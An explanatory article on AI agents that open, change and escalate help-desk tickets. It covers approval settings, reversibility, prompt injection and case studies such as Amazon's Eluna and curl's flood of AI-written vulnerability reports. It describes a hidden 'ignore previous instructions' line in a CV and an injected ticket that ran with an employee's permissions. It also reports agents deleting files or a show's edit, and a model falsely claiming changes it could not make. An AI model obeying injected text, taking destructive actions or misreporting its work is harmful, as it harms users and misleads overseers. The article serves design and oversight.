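# AI agents that open, change and escalate tickets, and the oversight they need

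## Ticketing systems and the language models connected to them

A ticket is an organisation's record of one request, fault or task. It holds a description, a status, a priority, the name of its current owner, and a history of what people have done about it. Most company help desks and customer-service departments use a ticketing system, which is software that stores and moves these records. Someone who writes to support about a missing parcel or a broken laptop has usually opened a ticket, whether or not they know it.

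People used to handle tickets almost entirely by hand. Ward (2026), in *Helping the helpdesk*, describes a typical case from about 2021, in which a user submitted a ticket and a member of the IT team eventually got to it and fixed the problem. Companies now connect their ticketing systems to large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, and let the models do part of this work.

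### The life of a ticket

Suppose an employee cannot open the payroll system and reports the problem through the help-desk form. The ticketing system creates a record, called a ticket, and sets its status to New. The status field shows what stage the ticket has reached and who must act next. Status names vary between products. *About the ticket lifecycle and ticket statuses*, part of the manual for the widely used support product Zendesk, lists six: New, Open, Pending, On-hold, Solved and Closed.

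The next step is triage, in which somebody reads the ticket, decides what kind of problem it is and how urgent, and puts it in a queue, the list of tickets waiting for a particular team. Her ticket goes to the IT service desk as an access problem. A technician takes it, a step called assignment, and the status changes to Open. Zendesk's manuals call this human technician an "agent", which is awkward now that the company also sells AI agents. He has a question about the error message, so he sets the ticket to Pending. When she replies, the status automatically changes back to Open.

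The employee changed departments last week and lost her payroll rights in the move. First-level staff, who handle routine requests, cannot restore them, so the technician escalates the ticket. Escalation means moving a case to someone with more skill or authority, or raising its urgency. At Boston University's IT desk, a ticket that moves to another group automatically changes to "Unassigned", so an escalated case can sit for a while with no owner. In the payroll case, the second team needs a manager's consent and sets the ticket to "On-hold", but the employee still sees it as "Open".

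When the consent arrives, an administrator restores her rights, writes her a reply and sets the ticket to Solved. By default, Zendesk automatically closes the ticket four days later. A reply within those four days reopens the ticket, while a later reply creates a new one that refers back to the old. If someone wrongly marks an employee's ticket Solved on the day she goes on leave, she may be unable to reopen it when she returns.

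The priority field also has large effects, because it determines a ticket's deadlines. In Zendesk, priority can be Low, Normal, High or Urgent. A service-level agreement (SLA) sets how quickly a support team must respond to a ticket and resolve it. Zendesk gives the example of answering urgent tickets in 10 minutes and resolving them within two hours. The software sets each target according to the ticket's priority, so any person or program that can change the priority can change the deadlines. Zendesk warns that if the field is blank, the SLA does not apply, even if the ticket meets every other condition. It therefore supplies a standard rule that sets blank priorities to Normal, which has a one-hour target for the first reply.

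### Fixed rules, and what a language model adds

Rules of that sort are old and need no AI. Zendesk has two kinds, called triggers and automations. Triggers run immediately after someone creates or updates a ticket. Automations run after a set time has passed, as in the four-day closure. Zendesk also suggests an automation that alerts staff when a ticket has had no owner for 24 hours. Both kinds pair a condition with an action. Zendesk's *Lesson 5* gives the example of a rule that assigns tickets opened by members of a certain organisation to the group that supports it.

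An administrator can read a ticketing system's rule and know what it will do. But these rules match fields or particular words, whereas people write in sentences. A rule that sends every ticket containing the word "payroll" to the human resources department would correctly route a question about tax deductions, but would misroute a ticket from an employee who mentions payroll but cannot log in, which is a problem for IT. A large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives, copes well with such differences. It can read the employee's ticket, recognise an access fault and choose a sensible next step, such as looking up her account, without a rule written for the case.

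When ServiceNow, a large seller of software for IT departments, launched an AI agent for its service desk in February 2026, Techzine wrote that the agent "no longer follows scripts". That description fits some products better than others. In Zendesk's newer tools, according to *Zendesk launches AI agents for employee service tasks* (Salivio, 2026), an AI agent identifies what the employee is asking for and determines the next step, and a second product then executes a workflow that the customer's administrators built beforehand. This design keeps the fixed rules and lets the model choose when to use them.

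### The agent loop

On its own, a language model only produces text. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes how the model lists the steps and the user carries them out by finding the document, creating the ticket and sending the email. An acting agent is a language model that chooses and executes such operations on a ticketing system or on systems connected to it. It does so through tool calls, which are structured requests for software to perform a named operation, such as "create ticket".

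*How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes the loop in which these calls happen. The steps below apply that loop to the payroll ticket and add a check.

1. The company's software sends the model its context: the text of the ticket, the company's instructions, and a list of the available tools with the inputs that each one accepts.
2. The model answers with a tool call. This consists of the tool's name, say "look up account", and the arguments, here the employee's staff number.
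3. The software checks the call (is this tool allowed here, is the number valid, does a person have to approve?) and executes it.
4. The software returns the result to the model together with everything that went before. The account is active, but the payroll rights are missing.
5. The model either makes another call, perhaps to escalate the ticket, or writes a final answer, and then the loop ends.

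Anthropic says, "The model never runs anything on its own." This is true, but the check in step 3 takes place only if a developer has written one. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* offers ready-made code that runs tools whenever Claude calls them, and directs developers who need human approval or custom logging to manage the loop themselves. Anthropic's own servers run a few tools, including web search, and the customer's software is usually notified after the operation has finished. When the customer's own software runs the tools, the action exists between steps 2 and 3 only as a short, readable request and has not yet changed anything. An approval or an automatic limit has to go there. An agent that acts has this pause only if someone designs it, whereas a model's advice always has one because a person must act on it.

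### APIs, credentials and MCP

To execute "look up account", the software usually goes through an API (application programming interface), the set of operations that one program offers to others. A ticketing system's API might let other programs create tickets, add comments and change priorities. An agent can also work without an API by clicking through web pages as a person would. King and Mendis (2026) write in *We built an AI agent for ServiceNow* that their company started with this method in early 2025 and later connected its agent directly to APIs to complete tasks faster.

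An API normally requires the calling program to present a credential, such as a password, key or token, that identifies the account it is acting for. The API allows or refuses each operation according to that credential's rights. The model doesn't need to see the credential. Claude, for example, receives a tool's description and the result of a call, while the code that makes the call stays with the company. But if that code attaches an administrator's key to every call, the agent can do whatever the administrator can, so the limits on the agent depend largely on how narrowly the company sets the credential's rights.

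The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a common format for connecting models to tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* compares it to a USB-C port. The maker of a ticketing system can publish a single MCP server, a program that lists the available tools and accepts calls to them, and any AI application that supports the protocol can then use it. Developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month by July 2026, a fourfold increase within the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Downloads are a loose measure of use, since one project may download the same kit many times, but they suggest that these connections have become common.

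The release notes for the July version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) include two changes that bear on control. Each call sent over the web must now carry the name of the tool in a header, so that a company's gateway can authorise or refuse the call without reading the body of the message. A tool can also stop partway through and ask the user for confirmation. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled" and states that there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny a call. In technical standards "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement, so a product can follow the protocol without ever asking a person to approve a call.

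### Prompt injection

The model receives the company's instructions, the results of tool calls and the ticket writer's words all as text. Prompt injection occurs when a model wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives a harmless example. A recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.

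David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and the title refers to an older attack in which someone inserts commands into a database through, say, a field on a web page. Programmers learned to prevent this by making the database treat such entries strictly as data. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because they have no built-in separation between data and instructions. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. On this view, prompt injection may never be fully eliminated, and designers should put most of their effort into limiting what a model can do when an injection succeeds.

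Tickets are badly exposed to prompt injection because outsiders write many of them, and a customer-service address has to accept messages from almost anyone. Willison (2025) summarised a demonstration against the MCP server of Atlassian, another maker of ticketing software, in which instructions in an outsider's ticket ran with an employee's internal permissions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the agent to a customer-service worker who acts for an employer while strangers try to mislead them. Employers cap the refunds such a worker can give because they don't expect the worker to see through every lie.

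Models have become much harder to fool. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks that OpenAI's automated attacker generated. The rate was higher for attacks that arrived through tools and external content, which is how tickets normally reach an agent. Willison (2026) discussed a trial in which 6,000 attempts to trick an email-reading agent failed, but still advised against deploying a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage. The advice also applies to help desks, where an attacker can keep sending new tickets with almost no effort.

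### What agents now do with tickets

Microsoft's *Using AI Agents for IT support* describes agents that do clerical work. They collect details from the requester, create the ticket, assign its type, team and priority based on past tickets, send status updates and follow up with teams about open items. Other agents carry out the request itself. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *ServiceNow unveils Autonomous Workforce & EmployeeWorks* that ServiceNow's first-level service desk agent handles password resets, software access and network faults, and passes a case to human staff when it reaches its limits or needs approval. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow debuts Autonomous Workforce, EmployeeWorks automation tools* (2026) describes a demonstration close to the payroll case, in which the agent helps a worker who cannot log in to the company's private network.

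By May 2026 ServiceNow had announced similar agents for human resources, finance, legal work, procurement and security, according to Fortune (2026). Salivio reports that Zendesk's October launch covers staff onboarding and offboarding, access approvals, laptops, employment letters and building badges.

It is harder to establish how well the agents do this, because most of the figures come from the companies that sell them. ServiceNow claims that its agents already handle more than 90% of its own internal IT requests. Zendesk counted 6 million workflow runs by 300 customers in five weeks and estimated that they saved 500,000 hours. But that estimate assumes each run saved five minutes, and a workflow can run without solving anyone's problem. Some results come from customers. Hitachi Energy's head of ServiceNow operations told Lichtenberg (2026), in *$96 billion giant ServiceNow doesn’t see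 a ‘SaaSpocalypse’*, that calls to the company's IT service desk fell by 25% after it introduced ServiceNow's AI to 70,000 employees. In the same article, a ServiceNow executive describes the technology chief of a large financial company who had built 30 production-ready agents but could not deploy any of them, because he could not say which systems and data they could reach or whether they were doing their jobs properly. ServiceNow sells a product for this problem.

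## Suggesting an action and taking it

The employee in the payroll ticket has changed departments and needs the Payroll Clerk role to enter her new team's hours. A language model correctly recognises an access problem but picks the wrong role, Payroll Administrator, whose holders can also see and change salaries. The harm from this mistake depends largely on what the company lets the model do next.

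### Five settings

Five arrangements between advice and unsupervised action cover most work on tickets. The table shows what happens to the same mistake under each one.

| Setting | What happens | Who makes the last decision | What the wrong role changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | The model names a category, reply or step, and a person carries it out | The technician, who has to select the role himself | Nothing, unless he follows the advice |
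| Draft | The model fills in the form or writes the reply and saves it unsent; a person can edit it and must submit it | The technician, when he submits the form | Nothing until he submits it |
| Proposal that runs on approval | The model makes a complete tool call, and the software executes it only if a person approves | The approver | Nothing if he refuses; if he approves, the employee gets the role at once |
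| Action with a period for undoing it | The agent executes the call immediately, and the software notifies a person who can reverse it within a fixed time | The agent decides to act; the person decides whether the result stands | She can see and change salaries until someone removes the role |
| Action without review | The agent executes the call, and nobody has the job of checking it | The agent | She keeps the role until somebody happens to notice |

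A draft and a proposal can look the same on a screen. The technician submits a draft himself, under his own credentials, and can correct the role first. When he approves a proposal, the software runs the agent's call unchanged, usually with the agent's credentials. This is supervised execution, in which a tool call runs only after a person approves it. Approving takes less effort than submitting, so it is easier to approve a proposal without reading it.

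A veto period delays the action, so a technician who objects in time prevents the employee from ever getting the wrong role, whereas an undo period starts once the employee already has it. The engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, summarised in *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare*, includes one level at which the machine acts if the user approves and another at which the user has a set time to veto. Some newer scales distinguish less clearly between preventing an action and reversing it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses a single level for actions that need approval, actions that the agent can reverse, and actions whose damage is limited in some other way, although of these three safeguards only approval stops a mistake before it happens.

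A single agent can also need approval for some actions and not for others. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes an agent that investigates faults in services on Azure, the company's cloud. In Review mode it proposes an operation, such as restarting a service, and an administrator clicks Approve or Deny. In Autonomous mode it acts and then reports what it did. Even in Review mode, the buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent sends emails and posts to Teams, Microsoft's chat program, without approval unless the customer adds a separate control. It must therefore wait for approval before a restart that may interrupt a service for 30 to 60 seconds, but it can send an irreversible email without asking. Microsoft recommends Review mode for incidents in production, the live systems that customers use, yet incident response plans default to Autonomous.

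### The argument for extra oversight

An agent that acts on tickets may run on the same model as a tool that only suggests actions, and make the same mistakes. The argument for more oversight of the agent is that its errors take effect before anyone sees them, they repeat at machine speed, some are irreversible, and the agent's permissions extend beyond the ticket.

An agent's errors take effect before anyone sees them if it acts first, but not if it waits for approval. How much this matters depends on how often agents are wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, judged in February that even leading agents were still unreliable enough to pose risks. Models have improved since then, but a company still can't assume a model that behaved well as an adviser will behave as well with tools. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus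 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models running as chatbots. But while a proposal waits for approval, the employee cannot do her job, and during an outage a slow approval could easily do more damage than an unnecessary restart.

TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes this to its handling of junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another. A technician could delete files that fast with a bad script, but not by hand. A ticket agent is usually slower, because it handles one record at a time and can go no faster than tickets arrive. Its errors multiply because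 ten copies of the same model with the same instructions will tend to misread an access policy in the same way, all day, whereas ten technicians will misread it in different ways and one will probably ask a colleague. This seems to favour a cap on volume more than a person reading every ticket. A limit of, say, twenty role changes an hour would contain the damage either way.

A suggestion tool needs only read access, but an agent that restores payroll access needs an account on the payroll system, which may carry wider rights than the task requires. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an extreme case, in which an agent with access to a production company's server reportedly wiped a finished season. The company decides how wide an agent's rights are. An account that can only assign the Payroll Clerk role would have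 prevented the mistake in the table in all five settings, without a reviewer.

### Reversibility

The remaining premise, that some errors can't be undone, matters most because it determines whether an undo period is useful. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, treat reversibility as a property of the action rather than of whoever authorises it, so a manager's approval doesn't make an email recallable.

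Engineers commonly sort actions into three kinds. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces this idea to database research from 1987. The paper calls an action reversible if a second action exactly undoes it. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further step can make the outcome acceptable, as when a company sends a correction after a wrong email or cancels a booking for a fee. An action is irreversible if nothing can compensate for it, or if doing so would take too much money or effort.

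*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets a stricter test for restoring the earlier state. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever is acting must already have the right to write it back without another person's help, and no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An administrator can easily arrange the record and the right to remove a role, but the third condition fails once the employee has opened the salary list, because removing her role does not erase what she has seen.

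Their scale has five classes, and each comes with a default for how freely an agent may act:

- A call with no effect, such as looking up an account, can run without asking.
- A restorable change can run, and the agent then notifies someone.
- A compensable change needs approval or a budget that somebody has approved beforehand.
- A change that is hard to recover needs approval every time. Waghmare and Sufi put access rights and credentials here.
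- An irreversible action should never run on the agent's own decision.

By this standard, the payroll request does not belong in the undo setting, even though removing a role takes only a few clicks.

The available counts of irreversible actions look very different, but they measure different things. Waghmare and Sufi catalogued 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, found 203 that change something, and labelled 115 of those irreversible in a draft made with AI assistance. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools again, 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 were stricter, although he was mostly approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents and classified only 0.8% of the actions as irreversible.

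A catalogue counts each tool once, however rarely it is used, while a sample of calls consists mostly of agents reading and editing files. Nearly half of Anthropic's calls came from software engineering, where programmers routinely keep every earlier version of their work and so can undo changes. Irreversible actions are probably more common at help desks, which message customers all day, since Anthropic's own example of such an action is an email to a customer. Claude classified each call separately, so the results don't account for how calls combined. Even at 0.8%, an agent that made ten calls per ticket would take about 80 irreversible actions in 1,000 tickets. The premise still holds, but only for a small part of what an agent does, and a company can often identify that part in advance.

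Undoing a change can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, let a second writer change a different paragraph, and then restored the saved copy. This erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. Another method, which compared the original, the program's edit and the current file, removed only the program's edit. When the program and the second writer had changed the same line, this method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Similarly, if an agent wrongly lowers a ticket's priority and a technician then adds notes and reassigns the ticket, restoring the earlier copy erases the technician's work.

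An undo button can therefore mislead users about what it can reverse. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a dialog that shows which steps the software can restore and marks the effects it cannot undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep working over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works exposed any rollback mechanism. It is often simpler to have the agent take an action that people can easily correct. Safin and Balta give the example of an agent that writes a pending case note, which a caseworker can amend before submitting it. If the agent files the final document instead, people have to seek a formal cancellation or an appeal.

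Asking before every risky action also has a drawback, because a reviewer who gets too many harmless requests may stop reading them. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and checked where a gate requiring approval for any change that was compensable or worse would have stopped the agent. The gate would have stopped the harmful call in all 29 attacks where they could identify one, though 11 of these depended on treating web requests as possible leaks. It would also have interrupted 651 of the 770 harmless runs that had succeeded.

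### Fixed rules have always acted

Ticketing systems used automated rules to close tickets and change priorities long before language models, without anyone approving each change. A badly written rule can also repeat an error thousands of times overnight. It is fair to ask why a model should need more supervision than a rule.

Fixed rules are more predictable than agents. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* presents this difference as an advantage of its agent. Scripts run the same action whatever the context, whereas the agent may respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and extra capacity in another. A manager can approve a rule once and rely on it, but cannot approve in advance a choice that depends on how the model interprets each ticket. Outsiders can also influence that choice through prompt injection, which does not work on a fixed rule.

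The objection is still partly right. In the Zendesk design, the agent picks from workflows that administrators have already built, so people can read every possible effect in advance and only the agent's choice is uncertain. An agent that can only resend an invoice or reset a password needs little more supervision than the old rules did, while one with a general tool for editing any record needs much more, however good its model is.

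### When staff accept every suggestion

The opposite objection is that if technicians accept whatever the model suggests, a suggestion is already an action in effect, and the distinctions between settings make no practical difference. People do show automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion even over correct information that contradicts it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists how to prevent meaningless approvals among its open questions.

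The benefit of human review depends on how many of the model's errors the reviewers catch. As a hypothetical example, suppose a help desk receives 1,000 tickets a day and the model gets 40 of them wrong. Reviewers who catch 75% of the errors let 10 through, while reviewers who catch 10% let 36 through, almost as many as if nobody reviewed the tickets. At one minute per ticket, the review takes nearly 17 hours a day in either case. Actual catch rates depend on the task and the workload.

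A company can roughly gauge how attentive its reviewers are by counting rejections. If reviewers never reject a correct answer, the attentive group rejects 30 suggestions a day and the inattentive group rejects four. The acceptance rates, 97% and 99.6%, both look good, so a company can interpret its own rate only by comparing it with a separate estimate of how often the model is wrong. To get that estimate, someone has to check a sample of tickets without seeing the model's answer first.

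So the objection is right about review that has become a formality, and right that advice alone can do harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information, which he relied on when he bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral. The chatbot took no action itself. But the customer wasn't a trained reviewer, and he had little reason to doubt information on the airline's own website.

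Even when reviewers are inattentive, a tool that only suggests actions has protections that an unsupervised agent lacks. It needs no rights to change anything, so a malicious ticket can at worst make it give bad advice. Its errors also spread only as fast as people work, and a technician who becomes suspicious can stop following it. In the example, a company that replaced inattentive reviewers with an unsupervised agent would let through only four more errors a day, but it would also lose these protections.

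### A bot that comments on incidents

D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, tested a bot that only advises engineers, who decide what to do. The researchers work at Amazon Web Services and ran the bot for 17 weeks with a team of eight engineers who took turns answering alarms and customer requests about a data-reporting service. When a ticket arrived, the bot searched the team's runbook, a manual of checks and repairs, and could also look through system logs. It then posted a comment with a likely cause and recommended steps. Half of its first comments appeared within 36 seconds.

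In the second phase, which began in the ninth week, the bot also returned to each ticket after the engineers had resolved it. It compared its first answer with what they had done, treated any difference as a sign of a gap in the runbook, and suggested an edit. An engineer then had to turn the suggestion into a change for colleagues to review.

The results are hard to interpret. The study covered 232 tickets, 77 in the first phase and 155 in the second, and had no control group. The mean time to resolve alarm tickets fell from almost 13 days in the third week to less than one day in the eighth, which D'Antonio and Xie consider a promising trend. But it rose to more than eight days in the seventh and eighth weeks of the second phase. Their weekly figures work out at about 4.2 days per alarm ticket over the first phase and 4.7 over the second, so resolution times did not improve overall between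 the phases.

Runbook changes also fell, from 28 in the first phase to 21 in the second according to the weekly tables, although the paper's text gives 28 for the whole study. By the tables' figures, the team went from about one change for every three tickets to one for every seven when the bot began suggesting edits. This does not show that the suggestions backfired, because busy weeks left the engineers less time for documentation and one fault could open several tickets. D'Antonio and Xie concede that their measurements do not prove their case, but the engineers praised the bot and wanted to keep it.

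The study is more informative about suggesting actions. The bot once recommended checking a log file that did not exist in that context, and a reviewer discarded the idea. Another time, when the runbook did not cover a fault, the bot brought up a loosely related page, and the engineer solved the problem by intuition. Neither mistake changed the service. However, D'Antonio and Xie warn against letting the bot read its own earlier answers, because a wrong one can lead it to recommend bad solutions. Even a comment changes the ticket's history, which a machine may later read.

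Their paper doesn't report how often the bot's first answer matched the eventual resolution, although the bot compared the two ticket by ticket in the second phase. That number would be the most useful one for a team deciding whether to let such a bot act.

### Eluna, an agent that submits picks

*Eluna* (Liu, Sreekar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes the action itself. Amazon's warehouses receive tens of thousands of tickets a day that ask staff to deal with expired, damaged or recalled stock, or to help with an audit. A scanning process handles about 80% of them. For the rest, staff at a desk used to read the request, look up the inventory, check whether the items qualified, and submit a pick, which is an order to fetch them. This took about six minutes per ticket. Eluna now does all of these steps in a median of 187 seconds, without anyone approving the pick beforehand,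 and leaves a worker only the physical inspection.

Developers limited the agent's freedom by turning the warehouse's written procedure into a kind of flowchart with 46 points. The agent receives the detailed instructions for each point only when it gets there. In tests on another warehouse task, models followed the procedure less accurately when they received all of it at once.

Liu and colleagues evaluated the agent on 410 tickets from one warehouse on one day. It submitted a pick for 84.1% of them (roughly 345), found no eligible stock for 13.7%, and left 2.2% to people. Experienced staff judged 94.4% of its solutions correct. Of the picks it submitted, 96.7% were right (its precision), so about 11 were wrong. It submitted 99.2% of the picks it should have (its recall), so it missed about three.

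A wrong pick, or false positive, is the more harmful error here. The agent sends for an item that staff cannot process, which wastes labour and holds up other tickets. After a false negative, the item stays where it was and somebody can still send for it later. Liu and colleagues therefore treat precision as the critical measure, although a missed item might be worse if the product has been recalled. At 1,000 tickets a day, the same rates would produce about 28 wrong picks. Staff can compensate for the error by putting the item back, but they can't recover the time.

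The evaluation has a weakness that matters for any agent of this kind. The right answer depended on the stock at that moment, so there was no answer key. Reviewers judged each solution while reading the agent's reasoning, which may have inclined them to agree with it. Liu and colleagues also divided the tickets among the reviewers to cover more of them, so the evaluation doesn't show how often reviewers would have disagreed.

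Checking every pick before submission would probably use much of the time the agent saves, and the inspection already catches a wrong pick before it goes any further. Acting first seems reasonable when an error causes some walking and a blocked queue. It would be a poor choice for the payroll role, where the person who discovers the mistake may be the employee who can now change her own salary.

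## Tickets that the software opens itself

Eluna and the bot that comments on incidents both work on existing tickets, but monitoring programs and email systems have opened new ones for decades. With language models, software can now also open tickets from conversations with customers and for problems that an agent comes across itself.

| Source | What triggers creation | Who counts as the author | What the new ticket sets off |
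|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring alarm | A measurement crosses a limit that an engineer chose, such as five minutes without an answer from the payroll server | The monitoring program's account | Often a high priority and a call to the engineer on duty |
| Conversation with a customer | The customer writes to or calls an AI agent | The customer, although software opened the ticket | In Zendesk, very little until a person takes over |
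| Incoming email | A message arrives at a support address | The sender, or whoever the sender claims to be | An automatic acknowledgement, then the usual rules and deadlines |
| An agent's own finding | The agent judges that something it has seen is a problem | The agent, on behalf of whoever runs it | Somebody has to check whether the problem is real |

A technician who doesn't understand a ticket wants to ask whoever wrote it. A customer can answer, and although an alarm can't, an engineer wrote the template for its text, so the team can learn what each alarm means. An agent that reports its own finding chooses what to claim and how serious to call it, and its run may have ended by the time somebody has a question. Such a ticket needs to name a responsible person or team as well as the agent.

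### Zendesk's AI agent tickets

Zendesk creates a special kind of ticket for conversations between customers and AI agents. In a chat, it works as follows.

1. The customer's first message creates the ticket. The software fills in tags for the customer and her organisation.
2. While the conversation continues, the ticket has the status Open, an "AI agent" badge and greyed-out fields. An administrator, or a member of staff with permission, can take over at any point.
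3. Ticket triggers, SLAs, routing and almost all automations do not act on the ticket. A rule that assigns one organisation's tickets to a certain group won't fire, even though the tag is already there.
4. If the AI agent finishes the conversation, the ticket becomes Solved. The same happens if four days pass without a response. The four-day closing rule, the only automation that works on these tickets, later closes it.
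5. If the AI agent escalates the case to a person, the status goes from Open back to New. The ticket becomes an ordinary one, and the rules process it as if it had just arrived.

This design does not disturb existing workflows, so a thousand chats that the AI agent handles alone do not produce a thousand assignments. But a customer who has spent 40 minutes with the AI agent has no SLA deadline yet, and if she gives up in frustration, her ticket still ends as Solved. Most of Zendesk's reports and, by default, the API's ticket lists leave these tickets out, so a manager who relies on them to count tickets will miss the cases that no person has seen.

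For phone calls, by contrast, the ticket begins when the call connects and always becomes an ordinary ticket when the AI agent finishes, so a person or a rule has to close it. Some companies had already built their own ticket creation for AI conversations and could end up with two tickets per conversation. Zendesk lets them turn off its own ticket creation.

### Answering before a ticket exists

*Before the Ticket* (Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella, 2026) describes an assistant for users of Purdue University's research supercomputers. Users ask the assistant first and file a ticket only if its answer doesn't help.

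A controlling model passes each technical question to two tools over MCP. One searches 849 pages of documentation and has a language model write an answer from the best passages. The other is a small model, Llama-3-8B, which the researchers fine-tuned on 11,244 pairs of questions and solutions from past tickets. The controlling model merges the two answers and gives priority to the documentation where they conflict on a concrete fact, such as a command.

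Barezi and colleagues tested the assistant on 400 tickets held out of the training data. Two other language models compared each answer with the ticket's solution and scored its correctness from 1 to 5. The documentation tool averaged 2.78 and the ticket-trained model 3.20, but the merged answers averaged 2.66. On 30% of the questions, the merged answer scored at least half a point below the worse of the two original answers. The preference for the documentation explains part of this, because the documentation tool was right less often on such questions. Always choosing the better answer would have averaged 3.41, but neither selection method the researchers tried did better than the ticket-trained model alone.

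The scores are weaker evidence about which tool is better, because one judge rated the ticket-trained model far above the documentation tool and the other found no real difference. Both judges ranked the merged answers last. Support staff had not yet rated the answers, and the study did not measure how many tickets the assistant prevented.

Help desk staff often solve a problem themselves and then write that they have, for example, raised the user's storage quota. A model trained on such replies will claim to have made changes it cannot make. In their training data, Barezi and colleagues had another model rewrite these replies as instructions for requesting the change. They then removed 632 pairs (4.7%) that still claimed an action or described a temporary state such as an outage. Their first filter had let through sentences like "Your purchased 2TB quota has been applied." A false claim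 does particular harm before a ticket exists, because a user who believes it won't file one, leaving the help desk with no ticket for the request.

### The flood of reports at curl

The curl project has kept an unusually full record of what happens when opening a ticket takes almost no effort. curl is free software for transferring data, and it runs in phones, cars and televisions. Anyone can report a suspected vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and a small security team has to assess every report. People submit most of the reports, but AI now does much of the work of finding the suspected flaws and writing the reports.

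Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project, put the rate at three or four reports a week in September 2025. Stenberg (2025) explained in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that seven maintainers shared the work and that each assessment took anything from hours to several days. Some reports were entirely made up. One in Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) described a fault in a function that did not exist and included a fabricated debugger session for a crash that never happened. The project stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities on 1 February 2026.

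The inventions then largely disappeared, but the workload grew. Stenberg wrote in April in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that 15–16% of reports were real vulnerabilities, at least as high a rate as before AI, and that reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. During one stretch of October, about ten came in each day, according to his newsletter, *Daniel's week* (October 24, 2026). A maintainer can dismiss a report about a non-existent function by searching the code, but a detailed and mostly accurate report takes much longer. If each one took only two hours, ten a day would mean 20 hours of daily work for a handful of people.

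Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says that these reports are typically accurate and that ignoring real vulnerabilities would leave users exposed. He is replying to opponents of AI who advise the maintainers to ignore the reports. For example, in September, Anthropic's code scanner found a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg, in *Category Archives*, calls it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time.

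curl then enrolled in the scanner's regular programme, and on 5 November a single automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The last had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 identified a real problem, but only five were what the email called them. Stenberg entered the findings in the project's tracker over several days to spare the team, and eleven of the bugs were still unfixed about two weeks after the email. He may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

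### Duplicates and false urgency

People who run the same tools on the same code tend to find the same bugs. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who works on Linux security, as saying that the Linux security list went from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day in early 2026. Most of the new reports were correct, but duplicates, which Tarreau said had never happened before, now came daily. In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". In the message, which Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reproduces, he complains that people spend all their time forwarding reports or replying that the bug was fixed weeks ago.

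A company can create duplicate tickets for itself by having several agents monitor the same system. If three agents monitor the payroll server, one outage can produce three tickets, and three technicians may start work on the outage separately.

Reports also overstate how serious problems are. The curl team could quickly place more than 90% of recent years' submissions below High severity, and Stenberg writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that researchers almost never understate a problem. This was true of people before AI, but at a help desk, an agent that marks its own tickets Urgent moves them ahead of waiting customers. It is safer for the agent to supply the facts, such as how many people cannot log in, and for a fixed rule to set the priority.

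### Loops

A loop can start when a ticket from one program causes another program to open a ticket. Suppose a company's agent writes to a supplier about a fault, and the supplier's agent replies with an acknowledgement. The company's help desk turns every incoming email into a ticket. If the company's agent misreads the acknowledgement as a new fault, it writes to the supplier again. Both programs are doing what their owners asked, and neither owner can see the whole loop.

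The total number of tickets depends on *r*, the average number of further tickets that each ticket causes. If *r* is below 1, one original ticket leads on average to 1/(1 − *r*) tickets in total, which is two when *r* is 0.5 and ten when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit, and the loop may run until a person or a cap stops it.

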